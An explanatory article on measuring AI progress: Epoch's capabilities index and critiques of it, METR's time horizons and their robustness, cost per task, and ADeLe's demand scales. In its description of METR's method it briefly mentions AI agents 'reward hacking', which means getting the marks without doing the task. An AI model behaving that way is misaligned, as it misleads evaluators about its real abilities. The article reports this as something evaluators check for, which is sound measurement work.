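Ho and colleagues looked for the values with the smallest squared errors. In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values. The method first treats all capabilities and difficulties within a very wide range as equally likely, then finds the combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that could plausibly have produced the observed scores. A system's index is its average capability over these combinations, and the published 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

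Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare two AI systems directly. For example, if one system is ahead in 80% of the plausible combinations, it has an 80% chance of being more capable under the Bayesian model's assumptions.

The method allows for noise in the scores and assumes there is less noise near 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, they should differ by 6 points when it is 90% and by 2 points when it is 99%. Epoch uses no information about when a developer released a model or how much computing power went into it, so any trend over time must come from the test results.

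A system qualifies for the index only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%. Once it qualifies, all its scores count. The rule makes sense because a system that gets 99% on ten easy benchmarks could be slightly or vastly better than they require. But it also means Epoch can't rate the best systems without a steady supply of new, harder benchmarks.

### The speed of progress

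Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and would be about 13 points a year on the published scale. When they repeatedly dropped some of the benchmarks at random, the median estimate was 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on one or two tests. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

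They also checked whether developers were inflating the results by training for the benchmarks they advertise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that a leading company had reported than on the others. This difference is less than three months of progress at the usual rate and could easily be due to chance.

The same capabilities can be used to estimate how much of the progress comes from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues assumed that:

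capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and *b* represents the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family shared a training recipe but differed in compute. The average *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore cut the compute needed to reach the same capability by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

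The estimate of six is very uncertain. The first two Llama families give figures of 5 and 4, but the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from all the models instead, they got about 3. It would be safer to conclude only that algorithms improved quickly.

### Looking for an acceleration

If AI starts to speed up AI research, capability might begin to rise faster. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect such a change, using simulated data in which they knew the rate of progress. When the rate doubled, the method usually detected it within two or three months.

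The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none. If there were a one in ten chance that progress had really accelerated, about three in four alarms would be false, even if the method never missed a real case. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

On real data, the method showed progress speeding up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the preset threshold of a doubling. A later analysis by Epoch AI also found an acceleration that month, of 90%.

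### The latest values

By September 2026, Epoch AI was drawing two separate trend lines. Leading models of the older kind had gained 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the leaders had gained 14 points a year. Some of the models that set records were:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
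|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none (anchor) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude Fable 5's 0.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro is tiny compared with the width of their intervals. The 36-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-4 is far too large to be noise.

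Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line had projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range. The comparison is rough because Epoch was still using its older method of estimating uncertainty in September.

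GPT-6 Astra's value had also changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. New results, a refit or the change of method could each explain a shift of 3 points, so anyone who quotes a value should give its date.

Lee also reports separate indexes for two subjects. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record, and 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch puts both indexes on the same scale as the general index, so 170 means Astra did as well in mathematics as we would expect from a system with a general index of 170.

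### Anthropic's internal index

Epoch publishes its code, so companies can build their own version of the index. Anthropic did so for its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web note on the method, the company introduced its version in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, according to a companion note, *Epoch AI*. Few results link Anthropic's benchmarks to Epoch's, so the two indexes' scores aren't directly comparable.

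Anthropic used the index to check whether its own models were improving faster than before. It fitted a line through eight of them, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above it.

A company with hundreds of private tests can measure its newest models in more detail and avoid questions that have leaked into training data. But outsiders can't check whether those tests happen to favour its own models.

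The index soon gained another use because of a proposal from OpenAI. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on capability limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

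oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists them. Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Developers can change the figure by altering how they train or test the model. And a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Four of OpenAI's models show the first problem, with Epoch's September values added for comparison:

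| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | about 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but scores well below o1 and o3 on both indexes. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

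The two indexes agree to within about 2 points on all seven of these models. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic took much of its data on older models from Epoch.

A capability limit only requires the index to rank systems reliably, since a system is either above the limit or below it. Companies would still have to freeze one version of the index, because refitting it could put an unchanged model over the limit. Measuring how fast AI is approaching the limit also requires each point on the index to represent the same amount of progress.

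### Whether every point is the same size

Epoch describes its index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about needn't rise in proportion to the index.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the index can't support this claim. To measure capability with a test, we have to infer the tested skill from the scores, and then the capability we care about from that skill. We can still rank people correctly when both inferences are quite rough. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we couldn't conclude that the first is 50% better unless both inferences were almost exact.

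In Epoch's index, the link function, which relates ability to benchmark score, determines how large each gain in ability is. Suppose three systems, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. On the logistic curve, the two gains are equal, so progress is steady. If we used a straight line, the gains would be 23 and 15 percentage points and progress would be slowing down, while a different curve could make it speed up.

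We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, and it matched the results about as well as the logistic curve did (the two explained 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation). They took this as a sign that their method was robust, which is true for predicting scores. But it also means that we can't use the scores to justify one set of intervals over the other.

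Lewis thinks the choice of curve is a fairly minor problem on its own. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, and a reasonable change of curve would leave the broad results much the same. He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. There is no obvious reason why progress on chess puzzles, science questions and programming should have the same relationship to general capability.

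Ho and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem less of an advance, or that the older data were too sparse. Lewis thinks the mismatch may not need explaining, because the model's assumptions produced the sizes of both gaps.

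### Benchmarks built around current models

Lewis's main worry is that designers build benchmarks to tell apart the models available at the time. He compares this with measuring progress by a system's rank, where one greatly improved model raises the top rank by one, but the same improvement released as 100 small upgrades raises it by 100.

New benchmarks could distort the index in a similar way. Suppose AI has almost stopped improving, but designers keep producing slightly harder tests that distinguish between ever more similar systems. New models would still climb from low scores to high ones on each test, and progress would look steady. A real acceleration could also look like a straight line if each new test covered a wide enough range.

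Epoch's equation can distinguish these cases because it estimates the slope of every benchmark, but this works only if all the benchmarks share the same curve. Without that assumption, we can only use something like Mokken scaling, which ranks systems but doesn't measure the distances between them.

Educational testing has a similar problem. Examiners who join tests for different school years into a single "vertical scale" can find that children's progress speeds up or slows down depending on the method. Examiners also have much better data than Epoch. A test for people may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, while Epoch has around 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

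### Did progress really accelerate in 2024?

Lewis offers another explanation for the acceleration that Epoch found. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, the tasks these models do best. The new benchmarks may have given those skills more weight in the index. A model that improved mainly at reasoning would then seem to have gained more general capability than it had.

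As evidence, Lewis reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 without a statistical adjustment that pulls the slopes towards zero. He admits that this is far from conclusive. The newer tests may be better at separating models, in which case the equation has handled them correctly. The older tests' slopes may also look shallow simply because recent models, which supply most of the data, score close to the maximum.

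Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already compared the index with three other measures. It fitted eight kinds of trend to each and checked how well the trends predicted later results. The index, a separate mathematics index and the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people, all showed an acceleration. The best description was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The result held when Epoch adjusted for how often companies released new models, so frequent small upgrades can't explain it.

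The fourth measure, based only on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model just five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions. There was also only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

Lewis thinks WeirdML, the exception, fits his theory. It is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, and it is the only measure that doesn't join older tests to newer ones, so the acceleration disappears. In the mathematics index, the only test from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the others. He makes a similar objection to the time horizon, which also combines several sets of tasks. If he is right, the three measures that agree may share the same flaw, so they don't confirm one another.

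Epoch itself warns that the measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train their models. Both sides can therefore accept that AI improved much faster in these subjects after 2024 and still disagree about whether its general capability also accelerated. More tests of programming and mathematics won't settle that. It would help more to give old and new models one fixed set of tasks from other fields, ranging from very easy to very hard.

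### What equal slopes would and wouldn't gain

The Rasch model is a simpler form of item response theory that gives every question the same slope:

expected score = σ(capability − difficulty)

This is the Elo formula in different units, and it has the same advantage that a given gain in ability always multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. A 1-unit gain multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question, easy or hard.

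When tests have unequal slopes, the same gain in capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by different amounts on different tests. By Epoch's figures, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. The Rasch model avoids this by giving every test the same slope. It would also let us compare two systems regardless of which questions we used, as long as the questions fit the model. If we converted the capabilities back into odds, the scale would have a true zero, at which a system never gets anything right.

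The Rasch model requires benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. The slopes of Epoch's benchmarks differ too much, so its index needs a separate slope for each one. An evaluator could drop the benchmarks that don't fit, but if most of the steep ones tested reasoning, the remaining set would measure something different.

Even a perfect set of tests would measure only the odds of answering questions correctly. A student who gets 6 out of 10 questions right has odds of 3 to 2, and one who gets 4 out of 10 has odds of 2 to 3, so the first student's odds are 2.25 times as high. That ratio is meaningful, but it doesn't mean the first student is 2.25 times as good at maths. Benchmark scores likewise don't measure how well a model does useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the models at the top of Epoch's index met the standard Epoch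 expects of its employees.

An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by converting the index back into expected scores. Instead of reporting a 10-point gain, the evaluator can report that a typical system gets 25% on ARC-AGI at an index of 140 and 72% at 150. Readers can then understand the gain without assuming that all index points are equal.

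## Using human working time as the common unit

An hour of work is a familiar unit, while ten points on Epoch's index mean little to somebody who hasn't studied it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled human needs for each one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes this measure as a common currency for very different kinds of task.

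METR calls its measure the time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that METR expects the system to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. It doesn't mean that the system can work alone for two hours, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### From timing people to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

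1. Pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length.
2. Run the AI six times on each task, and check for "reward hacks", in which it gets the marks without doing the work.
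3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has this equation:

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(human minutes)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A more capable system has a higher α, and the log odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length.

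Suppose three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up. The geometric mean of the three times is 60 minutes, so METR would treat this as a one-hour task. After timing many tasks and running an invented AI system on them, we fit the curve and get an α of 4.79 and a β of 0.69. With that β, the odds halve each time the length doubles:

| Human time | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
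|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The system's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. Its 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

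The curve's shape is an assumption. Suppose instead that an AI is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of human work that a task requires. Its success rate then has a half-life, so a system with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed at 25% of four-hour tasks, not 33%, and its 80% horizon would be 39 minutes.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

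### The 2025 results and the 2026 revision

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. They took most from two existing collections: HCAST, which covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and RE-Bench, which covers research engineering. They added 66 shorter tasks, some of which take a person only a second or two. The longest tasks take about 16 hours.

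OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued and also applied to real work, AI would automate many software tasks that take humans a month within five years. A working month is about 167 hours, so getting from o3's horizon to a one-month horizon would take about six and a half doublings.

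In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. These are some of the results, with a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
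| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The new tasks changed some estimates a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of a later version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested the models from before 2023, so both trends used the same early figures.

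METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new collection better overall and accepts a small change in what the horizon measures.

### Why the newest measurements are hard to make

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best systems couldn't do. Cotra, who works there, counts 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on long tasks, the data barely limit how high the horizon could be, so the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

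Longer tasks are expensive to time. If METR wanted four people to attempt a 40-hour task, it would have to pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts might fail. It measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid this expense by predicting human times from the results of AI models, but a horizon calculated from those predictions would no longer be based on independent measurements of people.

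Small decisions in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are still hard for the models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Even a routine evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to choose suitable software to run the model, repair broken tasks and review suspicious successes by hand.

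METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

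The update also included tasks that a computer can't mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has too few of these tasks to say yet how fast AI is improving at them.

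### Whether an hour means the same in different domains

A system with a two-hour horizon in programming does not always have roughly a two-hour horizon in other domains, as it would if human time worked as a common unit. AI systems fail some spatial puzzles that a person can solve at a glance, and a computer can instantly multiply two 50-digit numbers, which would take a person most of an hour.

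METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested this on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, video, operating a computer through its screen, and self-driving. Many of these benchmarks had no measured time for each task, so METR used a method that needs less detailed data, and the results are rougher than those for software.

The best systems had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics and programming, but their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

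Growth rates were more similar. Horizons in the reasoning and programming domains were doubling every two to six months, and those for operating a computer were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

An hour therefore doesn't represent the same difficulty for AI in every domain, and a horizon measured on software can't serve as an overall score. But where horizons grow at the same rate, an evaluator can convert the gap between them into a delay. If one domain's horizon is 64 times shorter than another's, it is six doublings behind, which is two years if both double every four months. This calculation doesn't work for self-driving because the gap keeps widening.

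An evaluator could also average the horizons. For horizons of two hours and two minutes, the arithmetic mean is 61 minutes and the geometric mean is about 15. Horizons have a true zero, so the geometric mean is legitimate, but the evaluator still has to decide which domains to include and how much weight to give each.

### Whose hours they are

How long a task takes depends on who does it. The person who wrote a program might need ten minutes to fix a bug that would take a newcomer two hours. METR's times are for newcomers. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, and warns that someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

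Any unit needs a convention, and METR states the one it uses. If METR had timed people who took half as long on every task, every time horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how far this holds. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 293 minutes after the March correction, that gives a range of about two to eleven hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since the people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded.

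ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which requires knowing who attempted which task. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the published figure.

Changing the reference group can produce very different horizons for the same systems. In early 2026, horizons estimated from WeirdML were almost four times as long as METR's and were doubling about every five months. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses an average AI researcher working without AI help as its reference, and a language model estimated the times. METR let people use AI on the RE-Bench tasks, which makes people faster and so shortens the horizon measured for the same AI system.

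### What a doubling means

Exponential growth in horizons doesn't have to mean that ability is growing exponentially. In METR's equation, the horizon in minutes is:

50% time horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

In the worked example, adding 0.69 to α doubles the odds of success on every task and raises the horizon from two hours to four. Adding another 0.69 raises it to eight. The same results therefore look like steady progress in α and exponential growth in the horizon.

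The trend in a system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete measured in human working time, depends on how that time grows with difficulty. If each extra level of difficulty doubles the time people need, a system that gains one level a year will also double its horizon every year. An employer may not care, because a system that can finish week-long jobs is useful in ways that a system limited to one-hour jobs isn't. But this possibility undermines the claim that exponential growth in the horizon shows AI's ability itself growing exponentially.

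Treating every minute of time horizon as an equal amount of capability leads to strange conclusions. With the March correction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. The 426-minute increase between these two versions would then be more than all the earlier progress in the history of AI.

On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. That is large for two and a half months, but not absurd. It is also very uncertain, because the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is only 25 minutes above the central estimate for Opus 4.5.

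Doublings in human time may not all add the same difficulty for AI, although METR's equation assumes they do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a curve that allows the added difficulty to vary. It predicted held-out results better than METR's equation. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking two minutes, while outside this range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

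This may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May that year, had a horizon of five or six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Most of that rise was in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. The equation doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force horizons to grow exponentially with time.

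A related objection, from Lewis, is that METR's collection combines several sets of tasks. If the short tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest and the long ones are harder, or the reverse, the trend will bend as systems move from one set to the next. Changing the tasks in the 2026 revision shortened the doubling time for the period since 2023 by a fifth, which gives an idea of how much the mix matters. A correction of that size affects forecasts several years ahead but leaves the recent doubling time well under a year.

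### When long tasks come apart

Time is also a poor measure of difficulty when several people can share the work. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them in an hour. It wants tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals another fault.

Cotra points out that tasks that can't usefully be divided among several people become rarer as tasks get longer. An hour of debugging is one example, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts, and a project that takes years of work nearly always does. If the split were perfect, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size by giving the parts to copies of itself. She doubts this would fully work, because people who share a project benefit from understanding the whole project,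 and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

One proposal is to measure a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take. Suppose a program would take one engineer a year, but a team of 20 could finish it in two months. The task's length by this measure would be two months, because much of the work can be done in parallel. Team time is arguably closer to a task's inherent difficulty, but it would be even harder to measure, since METR would have to hire 20 people instead of one.

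### Tidy tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can usually mark the result. Most jobs have neither feature. METR acknowledges that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when the work is judged as a whole by people instead of by automatic tests. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's job for a day.

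Company data suggest a large gap between models' performance on METR's tasks and on real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such figures with METR's trend. According to Faisal's account of Naam's results, the 80% horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

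Naam compared the internal figures with horizons he estimated from Epoch's index, rather than horizons METR had measured for the same models. To make these estimates, he had to extend the relationship between the two measures. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees give AI are impossible.

Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of the requests to the system in the worked example are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon from 30 minutes to seven and a half. Its 50% horizon falls only from 120 minutes to 84. If 20% of requests are impossible, the system can't reach 80% at any task length.

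A gap of 33 or 41 times at the 80% level could therefore come from a real weakness at messy work, requests that nobody could have fulfilled, or both. The companies could help settle this by having people attempt a sample of the failed requests.

### Money as the unit

Human time is only useful as a unit if someone can measure it, and that is becoming harder because many developers don't want to work without AI. Timing them with AI is also difficult. METR (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure of the time each task takes. If a developer supervises four agents on four tasks for four hours, and all four tasks are finished at the end, each task took four hours by the clock but only one hour of the developer's time.

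An alternative is to record the combined cost of the human and AI work on each task:

cost per task = human hours × hourly cost + cost of running the AI

If the developer costs $100 an hour and the AI costs $10 per task, each of the four tasks costs $110. Calculating this figure doesn't require anyone to work without AI. An evaluator could give similar tasks to similar people a year later, with newer AI systems, and see how much the cost has fallen.

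The combined cost also removes the need to choose between a 50% and an 80% success rate. Suppose a person can do a job for $200, and it costs $50 to have an AI attempt it and a person check the result. If the attempt fails, the person does the job anyway. The expected cost is then:

expected cost = $50 + (1 − chance of success) × $200

With a success rate of 50%, the expected cost is $150, so using the AI saves $50. It saves money whenever the success rate is above 25%. This threshold depends on the cost of the attempt and the check. If they cost $150 instead, perhaps because errors are hard to find, the AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to save money.

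Costs are also easy to combine across domains, because dollars spent on a contract can be added to dollars spent on a program. The total cost of a fixed list of jobs is therefore a meaningful figure, as total running time is for computers. The evaluator still has to choose the jobs and set a standard for finished work. Without that standard, a cheap but careless contract would count as progress.

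The drawback of using cost per task is that prices can change when capability doesn't. If an AI company halves its prices, the cost per task falls even though the system is the same, and the same job costs less in a country with lower wages. An evaluator can limit this by recording human hours and AI usage separately and valuing both at fixed prices, as statisticians do when they adjust economic output for inflation.

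The combined cost also depends on the skill of the person using the AI, so it measures the person and the AI together, which is often an advantage for a buyer. Two systems can have the same time horizon even if one works from a single sentence and the other needs an hour of explanation and correction. If the person's time costs $100 an hour, the second system costs about $100 more per task, so the combined cost, unlike the time horizon, includes some of the difference in taskability.

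## Describing what tasks demand instead of giving one score

The time a task takes people doesn't explain what makes it hard. Ten simple additions take longer than one, but they need no more skill at arithmetic. A method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") therefore treats time as just one of 18 demands a task can make. An evaluator rates each task on all 18, estimates an AI system's abilities on the same scales, and compares the two.

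The method comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint by researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and elsewhere. Nature published it on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

### The 18 scales

Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, and mind modelling (working out what other people believe and want). Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday life.

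The other two measure features that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, which matters because a system may have memorised a familiar question. The researchers also record a nineteenth figure, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess will be wrong (75% for a question with four options).

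Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example questions for each level. The language model GPT-4o read the rubric and a test question, reasoned step by step, and rated the question with a whole number from 0 to 5. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so the same work would have taken them roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

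To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three of them rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for random ones, and treated anything above 0.7 as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the researchers before discussion, and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's.

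An index of 0.86 still allows many small disagreements. By the usual formula, two ratings that are one level apart on a six-level scale score about 0.83, so GPT-4o could have averaged 0.86 by being one level off on four questions out of five. ADeLe's designers reply that there are no correct levels to compare with, since human ratings aren't a gold standard either. Some human raters struggled with questions beyond their expertise, and some couldn't explain their ratings afterwards. The designers also test whether the ratings predict which questions a system will get right.

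### Reading an ability from the results

To measure a system's knowledge of natural science, the researchers group questions by how much of this knowledge they demand and calculate the system's success rate at each level. They exclude questions that demand more of anything else, because the system might fail those for a different reason. At level 3, for example, they keep only questions with no demand above 3. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The system's ability is the area under this curve, as in the earlier measure of capability. This is roughly the level at which the system succeeds half the time.

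Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science on this measure, calculated from 3,785 questions. It answered 62% of them correctly. If we repeated each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the model's success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

The calculation uses no other system's results. In item response theory, by contrast, adding new systems can change every system's estimated ability. This is a bigger problem for AI models, which developers replace every few months, than for people, whose abilities change slowly.

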